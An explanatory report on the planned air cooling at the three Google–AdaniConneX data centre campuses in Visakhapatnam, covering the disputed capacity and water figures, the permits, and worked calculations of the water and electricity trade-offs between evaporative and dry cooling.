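# Air cooling at the AdaniConneX and Google data centres in Visakhapatnam

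## What was announced, and what is being built

The Google AI hub at Visakhapatnam consists of three data centre campuses under construction in and around the city. Visakhapatnam, also called Vizag, is a port on India's south-east coast that is short of water. Nearly all the electricity used by a data centre's computers turns into heat, and many large data centres remove it by evaporating water. On 18 October 2026 the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency, reported that AdaniConneX, the Indian company developing the campuses with Google, plans to use air cooling instead, in which fans and coils release the heat to the outdoor air without evaporating water.

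*AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, limit freshwater use* (2026), a PTI report published by Business Standard, also covers the water the sites would need for purposes other than cooling. The three sites together would consume less fresh water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, which is about 2,500 cubic metres, but this figure is given without a time period, so it means little. Landscaping, kitchens and facilities for workers would take around 80 per cent of the water. The sites would have their own industrial water connections so that they don't compete with households for the municipal supply. An on-site plant would treat the sewage, and the treated water would irrigate the grounds and flush the toilets. None of it would flow into the Mudasarlova Reservoir, which lies beside one of the campuses.

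The headline names AdaniConneX, but PTI did not attribute these claims to any named company official. It took the air cooling and the swimming-pool figure from "the project details", which could mean an engineering design, a regulatory filing or a briefing note for reporters. Most of the rest came from unnamed "sources with knowledge of the matter". The Adani group did not answer questions that Reuters sent in August, according to the agency's report in Oman Observer, *Google's $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). Google's public statements support the claim about air cooling, but not the volume of water.

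### Google's account of the choice

Google had announced the air cooling more than two months before PTI's report. In its August statement to Reuters, it promised "advanced air cooling to protect vital local water resources". A few days later Alexander Smith, who heads Google's infrastructure and energy work in the Asia-Pacific region, gave the Hindustan Times a longer explanation, which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced in *India* (2026). Smith said that Google had commissioned independent audits of ecology, watershed and noise while planning the project, and that the findings informed the decision to cool with air.

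Smith was more specific in an interview with the news agency AFP, which The New Indian Express published on 11 October in *Power, water, jobs* (2026). Smith said Google's water assessment for Visakhapatnam had "pointed to pressure on the local watershed", and that this had shaped the choice of cooling "from the outset". Smith also said that by 2030 Google would replenish 120 per cent of the fresh water it consumes. That pledge covers Google's operations as a whole and sets no target for Visakhapatnam.

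The claim "from the outset" is hard to check. Smith told AFP that Google carries out its environmental assessments 12 to 24 months before a project begins. Ground was broken in Visakhapatnam in April 2026, so the assessment there would date from April 2025 at the latest, half a year before Google announced the hub. But the Adani Group (2025) did not mention cooling when the partners announced the project, and Google did not mention it in its post on the groundbreaking. Google's post did promise a watershed plan to deal with "hydrological stress" near the campuses, so the company knew by then that water was a problem. The following month, Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) reported that Google had not answered questions about its water plans. At that point outsiders did not know whether the hub would use fresh water, treated water or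 seawater. The state's data centre policy proposes seawater cooling.

The best evidence on this point comes from an opponent, the civil rights group Human Rights Forum. On 19 May 2026 it wrote to the state committee appraising the campus beside the reservoir. In the letter, *Adavivaram data center SEAC has no jurisdiction*, the group complains that the developer's environmental management plan describes no cooling system. In the plan, the developer asked for 307 cubic metres of water a day for domestic use, flushing and gardening. The group called this "implausible by orders of magnitude" for a site drawing 512 megawatts, and concluded that the developer had either left out the cooling load or contradicted itself.

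A simpler reading is that the site would evaporate no water, so its application had no cooling water to declare and toilets, gardens and domestic use were about all it would list. If so, the developer was already planning on air cooling in the spring, as Smith's account implies, but failed to describe the system that would have explained its figures. This is an inference from a gap in a document, and it does not settle the group's complaint. Air cooling has its own drawbacks in electricity use, heat and noise, and officials could hardly weigh those for a system that the plan never described.

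The term "advanced air cooling" is also vague. Smith told AFP that Google had chosen it over water cooling, but the answers on water don't identify any equipment.

### Who is building it

The Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, and Google announced the hub on 14 October 2025 as an investment of about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030 in data centres, undersea cables and clean energy. AdaniConneX is a joint venture owned equally by Adani Enterprises and the data centre operator EdgeConneX. It is the hub's lead infrastructure partner, backed by about $10 billion from the Adani Group, according to IANS's *AdaniConneX to build 1 GW AI-ready data centre hub in Visakhapatnam*. A few weeks before that article, Young (2026), in *Google Acquires Land to Develop $15 Billion Data Center in India*, gave an older Adani figure of up to $5 billion. It is unclear how much of either sum counts towards Google's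 $15 billion.

Google acts through an Indian subsidiary, Raiden Infotech India. The Tribune's *Andhra govt allots 480 acres for Adani-Google AI data Centre in Visakhapatnam* describes a state order of 2 December 2025 that lists Raiden's "notified partners" as Adani Infra (India), AdaniConneX, Adani Power, the telecoms company Bharti Airtel and two Airtel subsidiaries under the name Nxtra. Raiden asked the state to let these partners share its incentives and to give all the land to Adani Infra. The government had capped the incentives at Rs 22,002 crore (about 220 billion rupees), according to The Week's *Google's Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22,000 cr as incentives from Andhra* (2025). The state's orders assign the land to the Adani side, where Adani Infra has a wholly owned company for each site, although Young reported that Raiden had received it. Airtel is responsible for the network, including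 a landing point for undersea cables at Rambilli.

Google describes the cooling, AdaniConneX leads the construction, and subsidiaries of Adani Infra hold the land and the permits. Google's statements about the cooling are good evidence of what it wants as the main customer, but they do not by themselves bind the subsidiaries that hold the permits.

Those permits came quickly. Indian law requires an environmental clearance before large construction begins, and the State Environment Impact Assessment Authority (SEIAA) of Andhra Pradesh issues it for these sites. The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre* reports that two of the site companies applied on 9 April 2026 and received their clearances on 18 April. The groundbreaking followed on 28 April at Tarluvada. The third site had its clearance by 12 June, when the Human Rights Forum was already demanding that the clearance be withdrawn,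 according to The South First's *'Ecological recklessness'* (2026).

When Reuters visited in early August, earthmovers were still levelling the ground below a hillside that builders had stripped and terraced, and the air cooling existed only as a design. Reuters puts the site 860 metres from the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, the same distance that the Human Rights Forum's letter gives for the campus beside the reservoir. Construction has continued through protests and several lawsuits. AFP gives 2028 as the opening year, and Young, citing the Economic Times, gives a target of July 2028.

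### Three sites and two answers on their size

*The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres* (Rajshekhar, 2026) places the Tarluvada site 30 kilometres north of the city and the Adavivaram site just to its west. The Rambilli site is another 50 kilometres to the south, close to the sea. The Adavivaram campus extends into the neighbouring village of Mudasarlova, and sources use either name for it.

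The first allotment was 480 acres, and by April 2026 the total had reached 601.4 acres. A field survey then reduced the Rambilli site from 174.8 acres to 159.8, and in August the state agreed to lease another 5.84 acres at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, as Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag for Adani Hyperscale* reported. The capacities in the table come from the papers the site companies filed for their clearances.

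| Site | Site company | Land, October 2025 (acres) | Land, August 2026 (acres) | Capacity in clearance papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | Vizag Mega Data Center Park | 200 | 266.6 | 1 GW |
| Rambilli | Vizag Rambilli Data Center Park | 160 | 159.8 | 1 GW |
| Adavivaram-Mudasarlova | Vizag Hyperscale Data Center Park | 120 | 165.84 | 512 MW |
| Total | | 480 | 592.24 | about 2.5 GW |

The last column does not match the announcements. The industry measures a data centre by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). The partners described a "gigawatt-scale" hub in October 2025, and the state's December order gave 1 GW. In April 2026, Power Line's *Google secures discom licence for Vizag data centre hub* (2026) also gave 1 GW for the three campuses together. PTI's report of October 2026 still gave "about 1 gigawatt".

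The clearance papers total 2.5 GW, compared with the 1 GW announced. In April, working from only the first two clearances, the Human Rights Forum objected that one announced project of 1 GW had become two of 1 GW each. Groundxero's *Environmental Clearances to Vizag Data Centre Parks Face Rights Group Criticism* (2026) carried its statement. Stop Dirty Data Centers' *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam* lists the same three capacities as the table, and Rajshekhar also uses 2.5 GW. For comparison, all of India's data centres totalled 2.2 GW in 2025 according to Rajshekhar, and about 1.5 GW according to Mongabay India.

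The total is harder to determine because the applications were separate. Each permit covers one site, so none has to include a figure for the whole hub. In letters to the union environment ministry, published as *Flawed environmental clearances for Vizag Data Centre Projects must be revoked* (Sarma, 2026), the retired senior civil servant E. A. S. Sarma complained that the SEIAA had cleared the hub piece by piece.

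The clearance papers are also inconsistent with one another. According to The News Minute, they put the combined power requirement of Tarluvada and Rambilli at about 1,626 MW, although the two sites propose 1 GW each. The figures might count different things. A data centre needs electricity for its computers, and more to cover cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. The usual measure of that overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Mongabay India gives a normal range of 1 to 2, and the head of the Indian operator Sify told it that the country's data centres are heading towards 1.3.

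A power requirement of 1,626 MW is too low for two gigawatts of computers, whatever the PUE (the site's total power divided by the power its computers use). The computers alone would need 2,000 MW, and the whole site would need 2,600 MW at a PUE of 1.3. A requirement of 1,626 MW would imply a PUE of 0.81, which is physically impossible because PUE cannot be below 1.

If instead the announced 1 GW covers only the computers, while the figures in the clearance papers cover everything the sites would draw, the three sites would need about 2,140 MW to run 1,000 MW of computers, a PUE of more than 2.1. That is above the normal range, and no one would design a new campus to be so inefficient, whether or not it was air-cooled.

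The numbers most likely describe different stages. The Tarluvada clearance refers to a "Phase-I", so the companies evidently mean to build in steps, and 1 GW per site may be the size they hope to reach. The backup generators also suggest this. The papers list diesel sets of about 971.5 MW for Tarluvada and Rambilli and 279 MW for Adavivaram-Mudasarlova, or about 1,250 MW in total. Data centres can seldom go without power, so the backup capacity gives a rough idea of the load the companies mean to protect. At a PUE of 1.25, 1,250 MW would support 1 GW of computers, which is close to the announced size. This remains a guess, because operators install spare generators and can also rely on batteries or a second grid connection.

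Google told AFP that it does not disclose power capacity for individual sites. Until it does, any estimate of the hub's electricity use, heat output or water use should include a low case at 1 GW and a high case at about 2.5 GW.

### How the water figures work

Water usage effectiveness (WUE), the water counterpart of PUE, is the number of litres a facility uses on site for each kilowatt-hour of electricity its computers use. It excludes the water that power stations consume to generate the electricity. Mongabay India gives a range from zero to more than 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

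The campaign Stop Dirty Data Centers assumes 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour in its estimate for all the data centres planned around the city. One gigawatt of computers at full load uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so at that rate it would need 24 million litres of water daily, and 2.5 GW would need 60 million. Air cooling would remove nearly all of this demand, so the campaign's assumption would then not apply to the three Google sites.

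Indian documents use different units for different scales of water:

- **KLD** is a thousand litres per day, or one cubic metre per day. The clearance papers use it.
- **MLD** is a million litres per day, or 1,000 KLD. It is the usual unit for a city's supply.
- **TMC** is a thousand million cubic feet, about 28.3 million cubic metres, and measures what a reservoir or an aquifer holds. One TMC spread evenly over a year gives about 78 MLD.

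Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a source, and consumption is the part that does not return to that source. A factory that returns most of the river water it takes withdraws a lot but consumes little, while water that evaporates from a cooling tower is consumed. PTI's swimming-pool figure is for consumption. The two quantities should be nearly equal on these campuses, because they discharge no wastewater and use their treated water on their own gardens, so almost nothing returns to the source.

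## How a data centre is cooled with and without evaporating water

A cooling system moves heat from the chips to the outdoors, usually by transferring it from one fluid to another. How much water a site uses depends mostly on the last step, which releases the heat outside. "Air cooling" can refer to that step or to a much earlier one inside the building, so readers can infer little about the equipment from the term alone.

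### From the chip to the outdoor air

Heat in a large data centre typically passes through three circuits. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) calls them the IT, primary and outdoor loops.

The IT loop removes heat from the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. In older systems, fans blow cool air through each server and the air comes out warm. In newer ones, a liquid runs through a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that sits on the chip. The warmed liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers, where it releases its heat before returning to the chips.

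The heat then enters the building's loop of water, or water mixed with glycol. This loop collects heat from the CDUs and from air handlers, which are large units of coils and fans that cool the air in the hall. At many sites the water then passes through a chiller, which is a refrigeration machine.

The outdoor loop carries the heat to equipment on the roof or in the grounds, and that equipment releases it to the air. If the liquid from the chips is warm enough, a site can do without the chiller and send the heat almost directly to an outdoor coil. A site by the sea can instead release its heat into seawater, pumping in a great deal of water but returning nearly all of it.

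The indoor loops lose very little water because the liquid stays in the pipes. Separately, some halls need moisture added to the air, and a few designs spray water into the air going to the servers.

Those pipes still need to be filled once. Masanet's rule of thumb is 11 to 38 litres for each ton of cooling capacity (about 3.5 kilowatts), or roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for a data centre with 100 MW of computers. In proportion, 1 GW would need 5 to 15 million litres, or two to six Olympic pools. So the claim that the three Visakhapatnam sites would consume less than one pool probably leaves out the first filling, unless their loops are unusually small. Cooling towers on a 1 GW site would use that much water in three to nine hours.

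A data centre with "closed-loop" cooling can still evaporate water. Sharad Agarwal, who heads the Indian operator Sify, told Mongabay India that the country's data centres have been moving for more than a decade to closed-loop chillers, whose water "is filled only once". That is true of the water inside the chiller's loop. But the chiller has to release its heat, and if it does so through a cooling tower, the tower evaporates water continuously. Even the outdoor loop can be closed and still use water. In a closed-circuit cooling tower, the coolant stays inside sealed pipes while sprays wet them from outside. Masanet therefore warns analysts not to read "closed-loop" as "zero-water".

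### Two meanings of "air-cooled"

Engineers generally call a data centre air-cooled if air carries the heat away from its servers. Such a data centre can still evaporate large amounts of water. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026), for example, compares liquid-cooled servers with a standard "air-cooled" system that has a water-cooled chiller and cooling towers.

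In the reverse combination, liquid cools the chips in a sealed circuit, and coils and fans then release the heat outdoors without evaporating water. Such a site is air-cooled as a whole, even though its servers are liquid-cooled.

Google uses "air-cooled" in both senses. When its engineers announced a product for "air-cooled data centers" in June 2026, they meant buildings that cool their servers with air. In its water commitments, last updated in November 2026, Google promises to protect watersheds "with air-cooled solutions", by which it means cooling that doesn't evaporate water.

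The statements about Visakhapatnam use "air cooling" in the second sense. Google's Alexander Smith linked the choice to pressure on the local watershed, and blowing air through the servers would not relieve that pressure if towers outside evaporated water. This sense of the term does not specify how heat will be removed from the chips.

### How Google cools its AI chips

Google has published a good deal on that subject, and for its newest chips the answer is liquid.

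AI racks produce so much heat in a small space that cooling them with air takes a very large airflow. Next-generation racks may reach 130 kilowatts each, nearly 19 times the level of 2021, according to Zhang and colleagues, and projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts are becoming common. Water can carry about 4,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, according to a StorageReview article on Google's designs. Removing 130 kilowatts from a rack with a temperature rise of 10°C would take about 12 cubic metres of air per second, or about 3 litres of water per second.

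*Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025) describes Google's move from air to liquid cooling. Google first announced liquid cooling in 2018, for the third version of its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). By the end of 2024 it had more than 1 GW of liquid-cooled capacity in about 20 data centres. Liquid cooling let Google pack the chips twice as densely as in the previous, air-cooled version, and the pumps used less than 5 per cent of the power that fans would have needed to remove the same heat. Each coolant distribution unit (CDU) has six pumping modules, including one spare, so one can fail without stopping the computers.

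The equipment has grown since then. *Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2025) describes a CDU that can handle 2 megawatts, and Google has published its specification so that other manufacturers can build it. Google's *Agile AI architectures* reports that several suppliers have already shown versions. In 2026 Google announced two chips, the TPU 8t for training AI models and the TPU 8i for running them. Both rely on liquid cooling, which "sustains performance densities air cooling cannot", according to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

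*Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) describes a unit that combines liquid and air cooling. It fits inside a rack, cools the chips with a small sealed liquid circuit, and blows the heat into the air of the hall. This lets an operator put liquid-cooled chips into an older building that has no pipes for them. But three units together handle only about 60 kilowatts per rack, less than half the density that Zhang and colleagues expect of the next generation. The unit would be an odd choice for a new campus, which can have the pipes from the start.

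The AI halls in Visakhapatnam will very likely have liquid-cooled chips, since Google's current AI chips already need liquid cooling and the hub is due to open in 2028. Neither Google nor AdaniConneX has confirmed this. Some air cooling would remain inside the halls, because cold plates usually cover only the hottest chips and fans cool the rest of the rack.

Google's material on cooling chips doesn't describe the outdoor equipment. The 2025 slides describe the heat's path only from the chip to the cold plate, the CDU and finally "data center water".

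### Three ways to release the heat

A **cooling tower** releases heat mainly by evaporation. In the common open type, warm water falls through a stream of outdoor air, and a small part of the water evaporates. This cools the remaining water, which collects at the bottom and returns to the building. The tower can cool the water to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that air can reach when water evaporates into it. Towers are useful in hot places mainly because the wet-bulb temperature is lower than the ordinary, or dry-bulb, temperature unless the air is saturated.

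A **dry cooler** works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air over coils of warm liquid, and the air carries heat away without any water evaporating. The liquid can't become cooler than the outdoor air, and in practice it stays about 5°C warmer. If the chips can accept coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler is therefore sufficient until the outdoor temperature reaches about 40°C.

An **air-cooled chiller** overcomes that limit with a compressor. A refrigerant inside the chiller absorbs heat from the building's water at a low temperature. The compressor squeezes the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outdoor air, and fans then blow air over a coil to remove the heat. The refrigerant evaporates and condenses in a sealed circuit, so the chiller consumes no water. It can deliver cold water even on the hottest day of the year. The compressor needs electricity, which turns into heat that the fans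 must also remove.

Whether a site without evaporation needs chillers depends mainly on how warm its coolant is allowed to be. Zhang and colleagues modelled 57 cities in 19 climate zones to find the coolant temperature at which a site could leave its chillers off for at least 99.5 per cent of the year. Coolant at 33°C was enough with evaporation, and 49°C without it, in every city except Abu Dhabi, which needed one degree more in each case.

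Coolant is typically well below 49°C. The same paper gives 30°C as normal practice for liquid-cooled servers, and a dry cooler can supply coolant at that temperature only while the outdoor air is below about 25°C. Visakhapatnam is a tropical city, so with coolant at 30°C the compressors would run for much of the year. The remaining fan-cooled equipment needs even cooler air, typically at 25°C.

It is unclear whether this will change by 2028. The chipmaker Nvidia says its Rubin chips can take coolant at up to 45°C, and Masanet expects warmer coolant to make dry coolers practical in many more places. In 2025, however, Google engineers Padilla and Iyengar listed colder coolant among the things that more powerful chips would require, along with higher flow and pressure. Google's sustainability web page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, also names "chillers or air conditioning" as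 the alternatives to water cooling and does not mention dry coolers, but it is general marketing copy and therefore weak evidence about any one site. The Visakhapatnam data centres seem most likely to use both machines, with dry coolers for the warmest circuits and chillers for the rest and for hot weather.

### Coolers that spray water only on hot days

As a compromise, many manufacturers fit dry coolers with sprays or wet pads that cool the incoming air, which engineers call adiabatic assistance. The cooler runs dry for most of the year and evaporates water on days that are too hot for dry cooling alone.

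The water use of such a hybrid depends heavily on the temperature at which spraying starts. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a closed-circuit tower that can switch its sprays off. When the sprays ran at any temperature above 1°C, the median WUE across all the climates and coolant temperatures was 1.21 litres per kilowatt-hour. It fell to 0.37 when spraying began at 20°C, 0.03 at 30°C and zero at 40°C. These medians include many cold climates where 30°C is rare, so a tower in a tropical city would spray far more often at the same setting.

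Amazon cools its data centres with air 90 per cent of the time and adds water only when necessary, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*. Although its water usage effectiveness (WUE) in 2025 was very low, at 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, its data centres used 9.5 billion litres of water that year.

An annual average also doesn't show when a site uses water. A hybrid site uses it on the hottest days, when people nearby may need more water too. At 1 GW, fully evaporative cooling uses about 1.5 million litres an hour.

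The phrase "advanced air cooling" has no standard definition and does not by itself exclude hybrid systems, but the statements around it suggest that it does here. Smith told AFP, in the interview that The New Indian Express carried, that the fresh water would go to "non-cooling facility needs". The PTI report, as published in The New Indian Express under the headline *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026), describes the system as eliminating "the need for water-based evaporative cooling". For three planned campuses in Texas, Google uses nearly the same phrase, "advanced air-cooling technology", and limits water to uses such as kitchens.

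The permit papers fit this reading. The developer requested 307 cubic metres of water a day for the 512 MW campus beside the reservoir. Fully evaporative cooling would use about 770 cubic metres in one hour, or two and a half days' supply. Spraying water to assist a dry cooler uses less, but the requested amount leaves little water even for that. This reasoning depends on the plan being complete, which the Human Rights Forum disputes.

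The companies seem to mean cooling without spraying any water, fresh or recycled, although nobody has said so explicitly. Google's policy for places with a high-risk water source is to choose "air cooling or recycled water", which makes recycled water an alternative to air cooling, and PTI's sources had already said the treated sewage would go to the gardens and toilets. But Smith's promise was about fresh water, so a hybrid system that sprayed treated sewage would still keep it.

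### What the companies have not disclosed

Google and AdaniConneX have not said whether the campuses will use dry coolers, air-cooled chillers or both, and they have not specifically ruled out adiabatic sprays. They also have not given a coolant temperature, design values for WUE or electricity overhead, or the share of computers that liquid will cool. The environmental clearance for the Tarluvada campus contains no figure for water use once the site is running, according to Mongabay India, which obtained the document.

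The coolant temperature would be the most useful of these numbers. An outside engineer could use it, along with the city's weather records and performance data for standard equipment, to estimate how many hours a year the compressors would run.

### How much water evaporation would take

The amount of water that air cooling saves is easier to calculate, because it follows from the physics of evaporation and hardly depends on the equipment.

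Evaporating a kilogram of water takes a fixed amount of energy, known as the latent heat, which falls slightly as the water gets warmer. Zhang and colleagues use this formula, with the temperature T in degrees Celsius:

latent heat = 2.501 − 0.002361 × T megajoules per kilogram

At 30°C that gives 2.43 megajoules. One gigawatt of heat is 1,000 megajoules every second, so a tower that removed all of it by evaporation would need

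1,000 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 410 kilograms of water per second

The tower would evaporate about 36 million litres of water a day, taking a kilogram of water as one litre. That is about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour (3.6 megajoules) of heat.

The tower needs more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves dissolved salts behind, and if they built up they would scale and corrode the equipment. Operators therefore drain some of the salty water and replace it with fresh, a loss known as blowdown. Suppose they let the salts reach C times their concentration in the supply. To keep the level steady, the salt leaving in the blowdown (B) must equal the salt arriving in the water that replaces both the blowdown and the evaporation (E). That means C × B = E + B, or

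B = E ÷ (C − 1)

Zhang and colleagues assume that C, the "cycles of concentration", is 9. Blowdown is then an eighth of evaporation, about 4.4 million litres a day, and the total comes to 40 million. If the supply were saltier, the operators would have to drain the tower sooner, and at four cycles the total would be about 47 million litres. Droplets escaping in the air stream add only about 0.2 million litres, at the usual allowance of 0.01 per cent of the circulating flow.

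NYOOOZ's *Visakhapatnam data-centre debate puts water and power readiness in focus* (2026) reports that a speaker at a public meeting in Visakhapatnam in December 2026 gave the same figure, about 40 million litres a day for a 1 GW water-cooled facility. The short summary doesn't name the speaker or explain the estimate, so the agreement may be partly luck, but the number is sound for a site that cools by evaporation. If the Google campuses are air-cooled as promised, they would save about that much water at 1 GW, and about 100 million litres a day at the 2.5 GW in the clearance papers.

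Of the 40 million litres, the 36 million that evaporate are consumption in the strict sense. The blowdown counts only as withdrawal if the site returns it to the source. A campus that discharged no wastewater would have to treat the blowdown or evaporate it as well.

The calculation assumes that the total heat is a constant 1 GW and that all of it leaves by evaporation. If the computers alone drew 1 GW and other equipment added a fifth, the water evaporated could rise to 48 million litres. Computers also idle some of the time, which lowers the figure. In cool weather, the air carries off some of the heat by warming up, so the tower evaporates less water. In hot, dry weather, the incoming air can be warmer than the water and heat it, so the tower has to evaporate more water to remove that heat too.

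### Modelled and reported water use

Published WUE figures are broadly consistent with this calculation, but few are measurements of a particular type of cooling. Researchers mostly simulate them or collect them from earlier studies. The table below shows the ranges that *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) collected from earlier studies, next to the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. The two company figures are the only ones that operators reported from their own sites, and they average every kind of cooling in the fleet.

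| Cooling | WUE (litres per kWh) | Source and type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | 1.99–4.00 | *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compiled |
| Liquid-cooled chips with a closed-circuit tower | 0.38–2.63 | Zhang and colleagues, simulated |
| Hybrid with evaporative assistance | 0.30–1.50 | *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compiled |
| Fully dry cooling | about 0 | *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compiled |
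| All Google data centres, 2025 | 1.15 | TechRadar, reported by the company |
| All Amazon data centres, 2025 | 0.12 | TechRadar, reported by the company |

The calculation for 1 GW, with blowdown at nine cycles, comes to about 1.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, near the middle of the simulated range but below the compiled range for cooling towers. Inefficient buildings probably account for most of the difference. WUE divides the water by the electricity of the computers alone, but the towers also remove heat from chillers and other equipment. A site that used as much electricity for overheads as for computing, and drained its towers at four cycles, would reach about 4 litres per kilowatt-hour if all that heat went through the towers. Modern AI campuses are far more efficient, so the top of the compiled range is a poor guide to what a water-cooled hub in Visakhapatnam would have used.

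Google's average provides a rough check on the calculated value. About two-thirds of its data centres use evaporative cooling, and the rest use air or recycled water, company officials told Axios (*Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash*, 2026). If the evaporative sites did two-thirds of the computing and used all of the water, their WUE would be about 1.7, the same as the calculated value. Both assumptions are crude, since the sites differ in size and some of the non-evaporative sites also use water for cooling.

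A dry-cooled site still has a WUE slightly above zero, because the measure includes water for staff and sanitation. The 307 cubic metres a day requested for the campus beside the reservoir would be about 0.025 litres per kilowatt-hour if its computers drew the full 512 MW around the clock. That is roughly a seventieth of what cooling towers would need for the same load.

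## What air cooling costs in electricity, heat and noise

Air cooling moves much more outdoor air instead of evaporating water, and it usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. The difference can be considerable in hot, dry places. Visakhapatnam is hot but very humid, and cooling towers work less well in humid air, so doing without them adds less to electricity use there. The extra electricity probably averages less than 5 per cent of what the computers use, but it would be much higher on the hottest afternoons.

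### Why humid air narrows the gap

Air moving over a wet surface cools it by evaporating water, but also heats it if the air is warmer than the surface. The surface stops cooling when these two effects balance, at the wet-bulb temperature. This is far below the ordinary (dry-bulb) temperature in dry air, which takes up vapour quickly, but only slightly below it in humid air, which can take up little more. A cooling tower can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature and a dry cooler can't cool it below the dry-bulb temperature, so the difference between the two is roughly how much colder evaporation can make the water.

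The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS, 2024) lists outdoor design temperatures for Indian cities in a draft of the National Building Code. Engineers use these to decide how large the cooling equipment should be. A city's air exceeds its design temperature for only about 35 hours in an average year.

| City | Dry-bulb in the hottest hours (°C) | Wet-bulb at the same time (°C) | Gap (°C) | Wet-bulb in the most humid hours (°C) |
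|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam | 34.0 | 27 | 7 | 29.3 |
| Chennai | 39.0 | 26 | 13 | 28.5 |
| Kakinada | 42.2 | 26 | 16 | 29.2 |
| Hyderabad | 41.0 | 22 | 19 | 25.4 |
| New Delhi (Palam) | 43.6 | 21 | 23 | 28.2 |

In its hottest hours, New Delhi is almost 10°C hotter than Visakhapatnam, but its wet-bulb temperature is 6°C lower, so a cooling tower there could make colder water. In Visakhapatnam's most humid hours, the gap between the dry-bulb and wet-bulb temperatures shrinks to less than 3°C because the dry-bulb temperature is only about 32°C.

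Based on these figures, a site in Visakhapatnam with dry coolers would have to use coolant at about 39°C to run almost all year without chillers, because a dry cooler's coolant stays about 5°C above the outdoor air. A tower that cools water to within 4°C of the wet-bulb temperature could supply it at about 33°C, which is 6°C cooler. In New Delhi the difference would be 16°C, the same as the gap between the worldwide thresholds that Zhang and colleagues found for running without chillers.

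The design temperature of 34°C may be too low for the campuses, however. Climates to Travel describes a very hot season from late March to early June, when the temperature can exceed 40°C, and gives a record high of 45.4°C, set in June 1995. The draft code also implies that the air is below 20°C for only about 35 hours a year, although the temperature fell to 12°C one night in January 2019. Both differences could arise if the code's data came from a weather station on the shore, where the sea keeps the air from becoming very hot or very cold. The Tarluvada site is 30 kilometres north of the city and could have hotter afternoons. Kakinada, a port on the same coast, has a design temperature of 42.2°C and is useful as a hotter case.

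The hardest months also differ between the two methods. Dry coolers work least well in the weeks before the monsoon, and cooling towers in humid weather, which comes with the rainy season from June to November. Nights can be cool from November to February, which helps both.

The yearly average affects the electricity bill more than the extremes do. Sharma, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilation Load Based Mapping for Indian Climatic Conditions*, used hourly weather data for a typical year in 58 Indian cities to calculate how much heat an air conditioner would have to remove from outdoor air, supplied at a steady one litre per second, to bring it to 24°C and 50 per cent relative humidity. Lowering the temperature meant removing about the same amount of heat in Visakhapatnam as in New Delhi, 42 and 40 kilowatt-hours a year, but removing the moisture took 230 kilowatt-hours in Visakhapatnam,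 against 100 in New Delhi. Only Nellore, farther south on the same coast, had a higher figure for moisture.

Working backwards through their formulas gives an average air temperature in Visakhapatnam of just under 28°C, with about 18 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air. Such air has a wet-bulb temperature of 24 to 25°C, so evaporation would cool it by only about 3°C on average over the year.

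### When the compressors can switch off

Engineers measure a chiller's efficiency by its coefficient of performance (COP), the heat it moves divided by the electricity it uses. A chiller with a COP of 5 moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity. Thermodynamics sets an upper limit:

maximum COP = T_cold ÷ (T_hot − T_cold)

Here T_cold is the temperature at which the refrigerant absorbs heat from the building's water, and T_hot is the temperature at which it releases that heat outdoors. Both are in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. The closer the two temperatures are, the less work the compressor has to do.

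Hot weather lowers the COP by raising T_hot, while warmer coolant increases it by raising T_cold. If the coolant is allowed to be several degrees warmer than the outdoor air, the site can switch off its compressors. Engineers call this free cooling, although the fans and pumps still use electricity.

### A worked example for 1 GW

Suppose the computers draw 1 GW and all their heat passes through chillers that supply water at 20°C. That is cold enough for halls where fans cool the servers, but colder than liquid-cooled AI chips need. The example compares air-cooled chillers with water-cooled chillers that have towers, and it rests on some round engineering assumptions:

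- The refrigerant absorbs heat at 15°C.
- An air-cooled chiller releases the heat at 12°C above the dry-bulb temperature.
- A water-cooled chiller releases it at 10°C above the wet-bulb temperature.
- Both machines reach half the theoretical maximum COP.

The compressors then use

1,000 MW × (T_hot − T_cold) ÷ (0.5 × 288) ≈ 7 MW for each degree of difference

| Outdoor conditions | Air-cooled chillers (MW) | Water-cooled chillers (MW) | Extra for air cooling (MW) | Effect on PUE |
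|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average (27.5°C, wet-bulb 24.5°C) | 170 | 135 | 35 | +0.035 |
| Visakhapatnam design afternoon (34°C, wet-bulb 27°C) | 215 | 153 | 62 | +0.06 |
| Kakinada design afternoon (42.2°C, wet-bulb 26°C) | 272 | 146 | 126 | +0.13 |

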